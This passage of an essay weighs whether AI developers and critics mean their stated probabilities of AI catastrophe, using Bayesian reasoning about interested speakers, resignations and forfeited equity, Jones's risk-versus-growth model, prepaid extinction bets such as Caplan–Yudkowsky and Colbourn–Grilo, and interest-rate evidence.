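Even a large survey with good data on employers would have this problem if it asked everyone only once. A better study would survey the same researchers anonymously every year as they joined companies, received shares, sold them and left. If their estimates changed soon after they acquired a stake, and changed back after they sold it, money would be the likely cause. If their estimates were the same before they were hired, the likely cause would be selection. Anthropic's listing has given thousands of employees shares with a public price, and they will sell at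 different times for reasons that often have nothing to do with AI, such as buying a house. A survey of them that began now could still provide a good deal of evidence, but only one that began before the listing could have shown how suddenly becoming rich affected their beliefs.

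## How far to discount an interested speaker

When an executive says that his p(doom) is 30%, a listener has to judge whether he believes it, and then how dangerous AI is, given what he believes. He may state a number he doesn't believe because he profits from it. If he is sincere, his financial interests can mislead her only through motivated reasoning, by distorting his own belief.

### From statement to belief

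In an invented example, a listener thinks, before a speaker says anything, that there is a 0.4 chance he holds a high credence in doom, say 0.3 or more. If he does, she expects him to say so with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, and has nothing to gain, she thinks there is still a 0.1 chance that he claims to, perhaps to sound interesting. That chance rises to 0.4 if he would profit from the claim.

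Of 1,000 people like him, 400 would hold the high credence, and 320 of those would say so. If nobody has an interest, 60 of the other 600 would make the same claim, so 320 of the 380 claims would be sincere, or 84%. If everybody has an interest, 240 of the 600 would make it, so 320 of the 560 claims would be sincere, or 57%.

People can also have an interest in staying silent. Suppose these people could lose their jobs for speaking up, so only 30% of the believers and 2% of the others do. Then 120 of the 132 claims, or 91%, are sincere.

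| Speaker's interest | Says it if he believes it | Says it if he doesn't | Probability that he believes it | Listener's own estimate of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 8.7% |
| Favours the claim | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 6.4% |
| Favours silence | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 9.2% |

The last column shows how the listener's inference about the speaker's belief changes her own estimate of the risk, assuming that she put the risk at 5% beforehand and would put it at 10% if she knew that he sincerely held a high credence. To be coherent, she must then put it at about 1.7% if she knew that he didn't, because 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1.7% is about 5%. After she hears the disinterested speaker, her estimate is 0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 1.7%, or about 8.7%.

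Proof that the interested speaker was sincere would therefore raise her estimate only from 6.4% to 10%. How much weight she should give his sincere belief depends on how good his judgement is, which people who argue about whether executives mean what they say rarely discuss. If she thought his shares had badly distorted his reading of the evidence, even a sincere 30% might raise her estimate only from 5% to 6%.

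A listener may not know which row applies, because it is unclear whether an AI company gains more from high numbers or low ones. If she thinks the two kinds of interest are equally likely, the probability that the speaker believes his claim is 0.64. This is lower than the average of 0.57 and 0.91 because people whose interests favour the claim make it more often.

In this example, the motive weakens the evidence without reversing it. The interested speaker's claim still raises the listener's probability that he holds a high credence, from 0.4 to 0.57. If he would say "30%" whatever he thought, his claim would be worthless as evidence, and her probability would stay at 0.4. It would fall below 0.4 only if she thought he was more likely to say "30%" when he didn't believe it than when he did, and a motive alone is no reason to think that. Similarly, Jensen Huang's chip sales might make his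 "0% chance" worthless as testimony, but they are no reason to think the risk is higher.

A motive matters even less when the speaker gives reasons that others can check. A garage that profits from replacing brakes may tell a customer that hers are worn out, but she doesn't have to trust the garage if she can measure the pads. Arguments about superintelligence are much harder to check, which may be why people so often consider who is making them instead.

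### Cheap talk and statements against interest

A number given in an interview is mostly cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it, whether or not anyone believes it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, but that it has to be vague.

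Suppose an expert knows how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The government doesn't know, and thinks every value equally likely. The expert wants rules 0.1 stricter than the government would want if it knew what he knows. The government can't take his figures at face value, because he would then add 0.1 to each of them. He can still credibly say whether the right value is above or below 0.3. If he says "below", the government chooses 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", it chooses 0.65.

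He has no reason to lie about this. If the right value is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits him equally. He does better by saying "below" if the value is lower and "above" if it is higher. If he wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter than the right value, nothing he said would be credible.

So a listener might learn from an interested executive that he is fairly worried, but not whether his credence is 20% or 35%. The comparison is imperfect because Crawford and Sobel's listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. Statements about doom can also have consequences for the speaker, since a lawyer could quote them after an accident.

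Lawyers have a related idea, the statement against interest. American federal courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they allow it if the original speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he thought it was true. The bottom row of the table shows why this makes sense.

Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence came close to a statement against Anthropic's interest. It was less clearly against his own, because he leads alignment research and may benefit if people think the field needs more money and staff.

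### What people gave up by leaving

Conduct can be more convincing than words. An act is a costly signal of a belief if someone without that belief would lose too much by faking it. Several researchers have left AI companies and warned about the danger, and some of them gave up, or expected to give up, a lot of money.

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper, reporting for Vox, saw an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the ban existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. In one such agreement, OpenAI offers to let the employee keep those shares in return for signing. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called threats of this kind "egregious and unusual".

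Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and didn't sign. In a discussion started by the LessWrong user simeon_c, he guessed that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, explaining that they had given up $85 for every $15 they kept. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 left.

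If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo never lost the money. After Piper's report, the company said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone and never would, even from people who hadn't signed. But he made his decision when he thought the money was gone, and that is what matters for judging his sincerity. How much he sacrificed depends on how likely he thought the loss was. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a court would enforce the threat. If Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance of losing $2 million, his expected loss was $1 million, which is still a great deal for a family with $350,000 in other assets.

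His refusal shows that he badly wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, which is the reason he gave. It is weaker evidence of any particular p(doom), because someone with a p(doom) of 1% might also have refused, out of distrust of the management or because he objected to selling his silence. A desire for fame seems a less likely explanation, since he wrote that he didn't know yet what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

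simeon_c suggested that donors could reimburse people like Kokotajlo, at least in part. More employees could then afford to speak freely. But if they all expected to get their money back, refusing to sign would no longer be costly, and it would tell the public much less about what they believed.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees receive no equity until they have been there for six. He therefore gave up shares he would have earned by staying two more months. Nobody has published what they were worth, although Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a very high valuation.

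Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if talk of extinction sold AI and lose if it frightened investors away from the whole industry.

He also gained a huge audience. His post had over 115 million views a day after he resigned, according to Mills. But few people would give up valuable shares for a small chance of reaching so many people, and his earlier conduct is also consistent with his account. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, an article on the website of the Polish radio station RMF24, reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously.

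Someone can leave a new job after four months for many reasons, including boredom or a quarrel, and an outsider can't rule these out. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was afraid that it would.

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up less. When he left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. But he was 75 and had other reasons to retire. Mills notes that researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years, so their shares had presumably vested. Hinton's remark to the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work may be better evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because most famous scientists would hate to say that, even if it also implies the work was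 momentous.

### Whether a believer would go on building

If resignations are evidence of sincerity, perhaps staying is evidence of insincerity. Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints at length in Turkish, mentions that people often ask why AI developers go on building if they really believe it could kill everyone. The suspicion behind the question is an argument:

1. Anyone who believed that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone would stop building it.
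2. The heads of the AI companies haven't stopped.
3. So they don't believe it.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the first premise. The listener from earlier thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a speaker holds a high credence. If she expects 5% of the people who hold it to resign in a given year, and 0.5% of the people who don't, his resigning would raise her 0.4 to 0.87, but his staying would lower it only to 0.39. If she instead expected 60% of the people who hold it to resign, his staying would lower it to 0.21. So resigning can be strong evidence that someone is worried even if staying is hardly any evidence that he isn't.

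Many believers will likely stay because they like their colleagues and have mortgages to pay. Plenty of people who know that smoking kills also go on smoking. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves.

The reply that others would build it anyway can make continued building consistent with a high p(doom). Suppose an executive cares only about survival, and thinks the risk is 30% if his company carries on and 32% if it closes and a less careful rival takes the lead. He should carry on. Another executive with the same goal also puts the risk at 30%, but he should stop if he thinks his company is making everyone race faster and the risk would be 27% without it. Both have the same p(doom), so you can't tell from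 that number alone whether either is acting against his beliefs by continuing to build.

The reply is also convenient. It lets a person keep his job and shares with a clear conscience, and nobody can measure a difference of two percentage points in the risk of extinction. Both facts make motivated reasoning more likely. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

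Several companies can use the same reasoning at once. Suppose the risk would be 10% if all of them stopped, but any one company stopping alone would raise it from 30% to 32%. Then each is right to carry on given what the others are doing, and together they keep the risk three times as high as it needs to be. An executive who really reasons this way should be eager for an agreement that binds everyone. So his attitude to enforceable limits, with inspections and penalties, is a better test of his sincerity than whether he stops alone, though merely calling for such limits commits him to fairly little.

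### How much risk the benefits might justify

A believer might also continue because he thinks the benefits are worth the risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told SIEPR, the university's institute for economic policy research, that AI developers think AI could be more important than electricity but more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for economic growth.

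In his simple model, society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. If people start with consumption c₀, they end up with c = c₀e^(gT), provided they survive, which has a probability of e^(−δT). If u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c, and being dead counts as zero, the best T is the one that maximises

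e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The solution is to continue until v(c) = g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the risk per year. Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, or u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If AI produces 10% growth and a 1% risk per year, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2% per year, g/δ is 5, and society should stop at once because v is already higher than that.

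How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which ū is a constant and a higher γ means that it loses its value faster. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. These are the results for a risk of 1% per year:

| γ | Best number of years to use the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
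|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ = 1, a benevolent and perfectly rational planner would accept a one in three chance of killing everyone. With γ = 2, the planner would accept only a 4% chance, because utility then has a ceiling. If today's consumption is set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Utility today is therefore 6, and even infinite wealth could raise it only to 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

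In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones also lets AI improve health, halving the death rate so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the "infinite wealth" columns, AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
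|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make a big difference because they don't lose their value as people get richer. On these assumptions, someone who expects AI to double life expectancy could put the risk of extinction at about 30% and still think the gamble is roughly worth taking. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His stated 25% would be just within the limits for γ = 2 and γ = 3, although he never said it was the probability of extinction.

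So the premise that no believer would go on building is too strong. But Jones's model does little to justify building now. It compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and Jones notes that it omits safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. With γ = 2, 10% growth and longer lives, total welfare in the model's units is 325 without AI and 458 if AI goes well. Building now with a 30% risk is worth 0.7 × 458, or 321, slightly less than never building. If five years of safety work would halve the risk, building after that work would be worth about 382. To prefer building now to waiting, a planner who believed in a 30% risk would need to think that delay achieved almost nothing.

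Wanting to consume more is also a poor reason for someone already rich to take the gamble. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so more reason to gamble. By his formula, a person who consumes 100 times the average has a v of 10.6 even with γ = 1. That is above the cutoff of 10, so he should reject the 1% annual risk that the average American would accept for 40 years. A billionaire who still takes the risk must be hoping for something else, such as status, a longer life or benefits for other people.

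The answers also depend heavily on assumptions about the future. If the planner cares more about later generations, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If people would also live longer, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would benefit from longer lives too. Few people would accept a 91% risk of extinction on the basis of a formula. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would want lower limits.

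Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion with their own model. A planner with a realistic dislike of risk might give up transformative AI altogether if nobody could reduce the extinction risk to zero. Removing the ceiling on utility can reverse this result, but the planner would still pay a great deal to make AI safer.

### Accepting a risk for other people

Even if a gamble is worth taking, that doesn't mean an AI company may take it on everyone's behalf. A patient may choose an operation that has a 30% chance of killing her, but her surgeon needs her consent to perform it, even if he is right that she would benefit on average.

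People can't decide individually whether to take the risk of AI. In Jones's simple model, a woman whose γ is 1 would accept a 33% risk and her neighbour whose γ is 2 would accept only 4%, but either both of them face the gamble or neither does. Stopping also imposes a choice on people, since a man with an incurable disease might reasonably want to take the chance. No option has everyone's consent, which is a reason for governments to decide, rather than the people who will own the shares if it goes well. Coxon calls the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

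An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and keeps building AI may therefore be sincere. If he is, he is knowingly risking the lives of eight billion people without having asked most of them, which is a more serious charge than exaggeration.

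## Bets paid in advance

People who doubt that AI developers mean their warnings often ask why the developers don't bet on them. An ordinary bet on extinction can't work, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Nick Bostrom remarked in a footnote in *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction.

A prepaid bet avoids this problem because the optimist pays at the start, while the pessimist still has time to spend the money. If the world survives to an agreed date, the pessimist repays a larger sum. The economist Garett Jones, who described the idea for Econlib (2012), called it "uninsurance", because the pessimist, like an insurer, collects a premium at the start but pays out only if there is no disaster. He thought an optimist should be satisfied with $2 back for every $1 after twelve years if the pessimist put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if he didn't.

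Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2007, for two people who expect the apocalypse in different years. The one who expects it in 2030 pays the other a fixed amount every year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the other pays back twice as much every year until 2030. Yudkowsky later decided that this wouldn't work, according to John Maxwell in *2007 Articles/Summaries*, an index of old LessWrong posts. In 2017, Yudkowsky made a simpler prepaid bet.

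### Which terms a pessimist should accept

Let p be the pessimist's credence that the world will end before the repayment date. For each dollar he receives now, he owes M dollars in T years if the world has not ended. Let r be his real discount rate, the yearly return after inflation that makes later money as good to him as money now. If r is 3%, he is indifferent between $100 today and $103, in today's prices, a year from now.

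A debt of M dollars due in T years is worth M/(1 + r)^T today. He gives only a probability of 1 − p to having to pay it, so he expects it to cost him (1 − p) × M/(1 + r)^T. He gains if that is less than the dollar he received, which is the case when

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / M.

An optimist with the same discount rate expects to gain if his credence in doom is below that threshold. So both sides expect to gain when the threshold lies between their credences.

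Suppose a bet lasts ten years and both sides discount at 3% a year. Since 1.03^10 is about 1.34, a pessimist with a credence of 0.3 would repay up to 1.34/0.7, or 1.92 times the stake. An optimist with a credence of 0.01 would want at least 1.34/0.99, or 1.36 times the stake. Any multiple in between suits both. If they settle on 1.6 and the stake is $1,000, the pessimist expects to gain about $167 in today's money and the optimist about $179.

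Those multiples are equivalent to interest rates of 6.7% and 3.1% a year. So someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die within ten years and someone who thinks the chance is 1% differ by only about 3.6 percentage points of annual interest. Banks often charge two customers rates that differ by more than that, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI had permanently taken over but left a few thousand people alive there.

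The money doubles in 13 years, so M is 2 and T is 13. The credence at which Yudkowsky starts to gain depends heavily on his discount rate:

| Real discount rate | Yudkowsky gains if his credence in doom by 2030 is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Anyone who could earn more than 5.5% a year after inflation, or who owed debt at a higher rate than that, should have taken Yudkowsky's side even if they thought AI was harmless. Caplan saw this and called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. An onlooker who doesn't know Yudkowsky's discount rate can infer hardly anything about his p(doom) from his acceptance.

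Yudkowsky's motives make it even harder to infer a probability from the bet. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the AI system AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. So he thought he would put Caplan's luck to use by having him bet on the world's survival. He added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for, which sounds pessimistic but doesn't give a probability.

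A reader who comments as entirelyuseless mentioned a smaller bet that tests Yudkowsky's opinions better. In 2008 this reader paid him $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of that outcome is below 1%. His side of the bet is close to the conditional claim he later made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

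### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn is an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In 2024 he thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest bet Colbourn is known to have made. The other bettor, Vasco Grilo, had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to prefer animal charities. He puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year.

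On 4 June 2024, Grilo announced a bet with Colbourn on extinction by the end of 2027. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028. At a discount rate of 5%, Colbourn expects to gain if his credence in extinction by the end of 2027 is above about 40%. In the comments, Grilo estimated that Colbourn expected to lose a little, because Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028. That estimate leaves out discounting, and at a rate of 5%, Colbourn would expect to gain with a credence just under 50%.

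Colbourn made a smaller deal in March 2025 with a forum user called bruce, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised two payments, each owed only if more than a billion biological humans were alive when it fell due (bruce, 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*). In 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted, but with less than four years to run. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) calls this a much better deal for himself than the original, but adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

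| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humanity survives, before inflation | Due | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | about 20% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | more than 19% |

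Colbourn's bets are more informative than Yudkowsky's because they are much shorter. Raising the discount rate from 0% to 5% lowers the threshold from 50% to 39% over four years, but from 50% to 6% over 13 years. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 20% after inflation, which few people would do if they thought AI was harmless.

Colbourn offered to bet far more, up to $250,000, and said that at worst he could sell a house he rents out. He told Grilo in 2024 that the offer had been on X for nearly a year and that one person had accepted it, for about $30. He also said he had tried and failed to interest Caplan, so Caplan may have overlooked him when writing in 2026 that nobody since Yudkowsky had tried to make the same bet.

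After Grilo published the terms, many optimists offered bets in the comments, ranging from $100 to six figures. But some wanted security for the repayment, and Colbourn preferred an opponent hostile to his cause, such as an "e/acc" (someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible). He thought a bet against people who already took AI risk seriously would be a weaker signal.

### Whether it is only a loan

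In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He thought the bet was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put predictions on record, but that without the publicity it was just a loan.

He is right that every lender bears the risk that the world will end before the borrower repays. But the bet's interest rate is still informative. If a pessimist accepts a higher rate than a bank would charge him, he must have some reason, and expecting never to repay is one.

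The objection applies more strongly to a pessimist's choice between lenders. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, said Colbourn could have done better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI, and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. He would have owed about €14,200 by January 2028 at 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%. Either would have been cheaper than €20,000 plus inflation, if his collateral kept its value. Grilo thought anyone who would gain from both should borrow from the bank first and then bet.

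Caplan turns the point against the pessimists, but his argument works only against those who think the world is very likely to end very soon. He says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy his final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But a 10% risk over ten years, the least that Evan Hubinger's statement allows, justifies paying only about 1.1 percentage points more interest than one would otherwise pay. A 30% risk justifies about 3.7 points more. A researcher whose savings earn 3% after inflation and who would pay 8% on a personal loan shouldn't borrow to spend at either level of risk.

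### Default, and money that nobody can spend

Garett Jones thought uninsurance was hard to sell because the optimist might not trust the pessimist to repay, not because of the apocalypse. In the ten-year example, the optimist wanted 1.36 times his money back. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist won't pay even if the world survives, he will want 1.36/0.8, or 1.70 times his money. If he thinks the chance of default is above 29%, he will want more than the 1.92 times that the pessimist is willing to repay, and no deal is possible.

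Sincere pessimists may be especially likely to default. Sasha, another commenter on Grilo's post, pointed out that a person who is almost sure of doom has little reason to worry about his reputation in 2028 and good reason to spend the money on preventing doom. Doubt about repayment also makes accepting the bet weaker evidence of pessimism, because someone who doesn't intend to repay will take the money whatever he believes.

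Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was what had got the world into this mess. Grilo found him trustworthy enough, calculating that he would break even if he received 60% of the promised money and expecting about 90%. Optimists who don't know Colbourn personally would need a stronger assurance, so bruce published a legal template for a conditional gift. But he warned that a court might not enforce it, and Colbourn had heard that a contract with his house as collateral might not be enforceable either.

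Setting aside the repayment at the start would protect the optimist, but it would leave the pessimist worse off than if she had refused the bet. If she receives $1,000 and locks up $2,000 of her own, she has $1,000 less to spend before the end, which she expects soon. Yudkowsky and others made this argument against Colbourn's plans. Money also helps a pessimist only if she spends it. If she leaves the $1,000 in her account, she gains nothing if the world ends and owes interest if it survives.

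Colbourn reasonably replied that he gave the world about a 50% chance of lasting beyond five years and would keep about half his money for that case anyway. He could use those savings as collateral without reducing what he can do now. This works for someone with a middling p(doom) and a lot of savings, but not for someone who is nearly certain of doom and has already spent everything, even though she should be the keenest to bet.

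The objection that extra money is of little use before the end also depends on what the pessimist wants to do with it. An extra $100 won't improve a comfortable person's last years by much. But Colbourn gave the money to PauseAI, a campaign he hoped would prevent the disaster, and he thought $10,000 in 2024 would do far more good there than about twice as much at the end of 2027. That preference makes his credence harder to infer, because it implies a very high effective discount rate, and he might have accepted the bet with a p(doom) well below 40%.

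Researchers can avoid the default problem by paying everyone themselves, so that nobody has to repay anything. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) studied members of a group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. The researchers offered them prizes of varying sizes before and after that date. Someone who is sure the world will end should prefer a tiny prize beforehand to a huge one afterwards. The answers pointed to extreme and sincere belief. A short delay also makes ordinary impatience a minor factor. Researchers could offer AI developers a similar choice, but few developers expect doom within weeks, and over ten years the discount rate would become a problem again.

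### Publicity and small stakes

Colbourn said he bet mainly to signal how serious he was, and he hoped someone else would come to take the danger as seriously as he did. A commenter objected that accepting financially bad bets for publicity, and presenting them as statements of belief, makes it harder for everyone to know what the bettors actually think.

Side benefits such as attention are a serious problem for small bets. If the attention Yudkowsky received in 2017 was worth $100 to him, then with the $100 advance he got $200 of value for a promise to repay at most $200 in today's prices, so he couldn't lose, whatever his p(doom) was. The same is true of Caplan, who got two blog posts and the chance to extend his winning record. Another reader, Silas Barta, mocked the idea that a trivial sum could prove someone's sincerity about the most important matters of the day.

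Larger bets are better evidence of belief, because publicity doesn't grow in proportion to the stake. A $250,000 bet wouldn't attract 2,500 times as much attention as a $100 one, and few people would pay that much more just for publicity. In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), the trader Marcus Abramovitch made the general point that small bets allow cheap signalling.

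The sum also has to be large for the person betting. Colbourn told Grilo that he expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027 if AI didn't radically change the world. Losing €20,000 wouldn't ruin him, but it's a good deal more than most people would pay to make a point.

### What a refusal shows

Many people with a high p(doom) should refuse Caplan's terms. Because they would have to repay double the money in less than four years, the bet is worth taking only if they put the probability of doom by then above roughly 45%, at a discount rate of 3%. If the risk is the same every year, Alex Turner's one in three within ten years comes to about 12% by January 2030, and 50% within ten years, the lower limit of what Nate Soares has said, comes to about 20%. Both figures are below the threshold, so refusing the bet would be consistent with their stated probabilities.

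The terms of a bet can be set closer to the speaker's stated probability. At a discount rate of 3%, Turner should be just about willing to repay double the money after ten years. Refusing would count slightly against his sincerity, but he might also refuse because he can borrow at a lower rate, fears that his opponent's heirs would pursue him in a dispute, has no use for the money, or dislikes profiting from a prediction that his family will die.

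Someone who expects doom in 2032 can be right and still lose a bet that ends in 2030. Colbourn told readers he had made an exception in agreeing to a date as early as the end of 2027 and would be more comfortable with five years.

Refusing the bet is much stronger evidence of disbelief when the stated probability is extreme. Someone who puts extinction by January 2030 at 90% should be willing to repay about 11 times the sum she receives, again at a discount rate of 3%. If she trusts her opponent and wants money for her cause but won't repay even double, she probably doesn't believe the 90% in a way that guides her actions.

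### What the test shows about an optimist

Caplan scoffs at the prospect of AI killing everyone, but his bet with Colbourn shows only that his credence is below roughly 45%, if his discount rate is 3%. Grilo's bet also shows only an upper limit. At his own 5% discount rate, and expecting to receive 90% of the benefits, he would gain as long as his credence in extinction by the end of 2027 was below about a third. He says the risk is one in ten million a year, but someone whose credence was 30% should have accepted the same terms.

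An optimist could reveal more by accepting a lower multiple, but there is a limit. In the ten-year example, someone with a credence of 1% needs 3.1% interest and someone with a credence of one in a million needs 3.0%, a difference too small to detect in any real negotiation. Prepaid bets therefore can't show whether Jensen Huang's "0% chance" is sincere or whether he privately thinks the risk is 1%.

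The optimist also risks very little that he would be alive to miss. If Caplan is wrong about extinction, he won't get the $250, but he'll be dead and unable to spend it. He said in 2017 that he would gladly have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended. A pessimist who is wrong has to come up with the money and face the people who disagreed with her.

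*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets, one he could lose and have to pay. He will owe Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically in at least one year by the end of 2044. One way for Karnofsky to win involves inflation-adjusted world output at least quadrupling. Karnofsky suspects that AI will bring dramatic change but is undecided whether it will be good or bad, while Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. The bet is a good test of Caplan's reason for optimism. It wouldn't test Huang's, because anyone who expects AI to make everyone rich without killing anyone should take Karnofsky's side.

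## Bonds, interest rates and market prices

Bond prices might reflect how likely millions of investors think a catastrophe is, since lenders, like the optimist in a prepaid bet, get their money back only if the world survives. Greg Colbourn's bets reflect only his views and those of the handful of people who bet against him.

### What doom would do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, economics researchers, set out the argument in a 2023 forum post. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect AI to make them very rich later. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Low long-term real rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome.

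The academic version, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. The rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, is ρ. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for an AI boom, gives 31%.

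Extinction risk raises ρ. A 30% risk spread evenly over ten years is a continuous hazard of −ln(0.7)/10, or about 3.6% a year, which the formula adds directly to the interest rate. At the end of 2022 the American ten-year real rate was 1.6%, so an inflation-adjusted promise of $100 in ten years cost about $85. If every investor had believed there was a 30% chance of extinction before the payment was due, the promise would have been worth 30% less, or about $60. That price implies a yield of 5.3%, and real rates in the forum post's data had never gone above 5%.

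Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, there was "easily $1 trillion" to be made in American government bonds alone.

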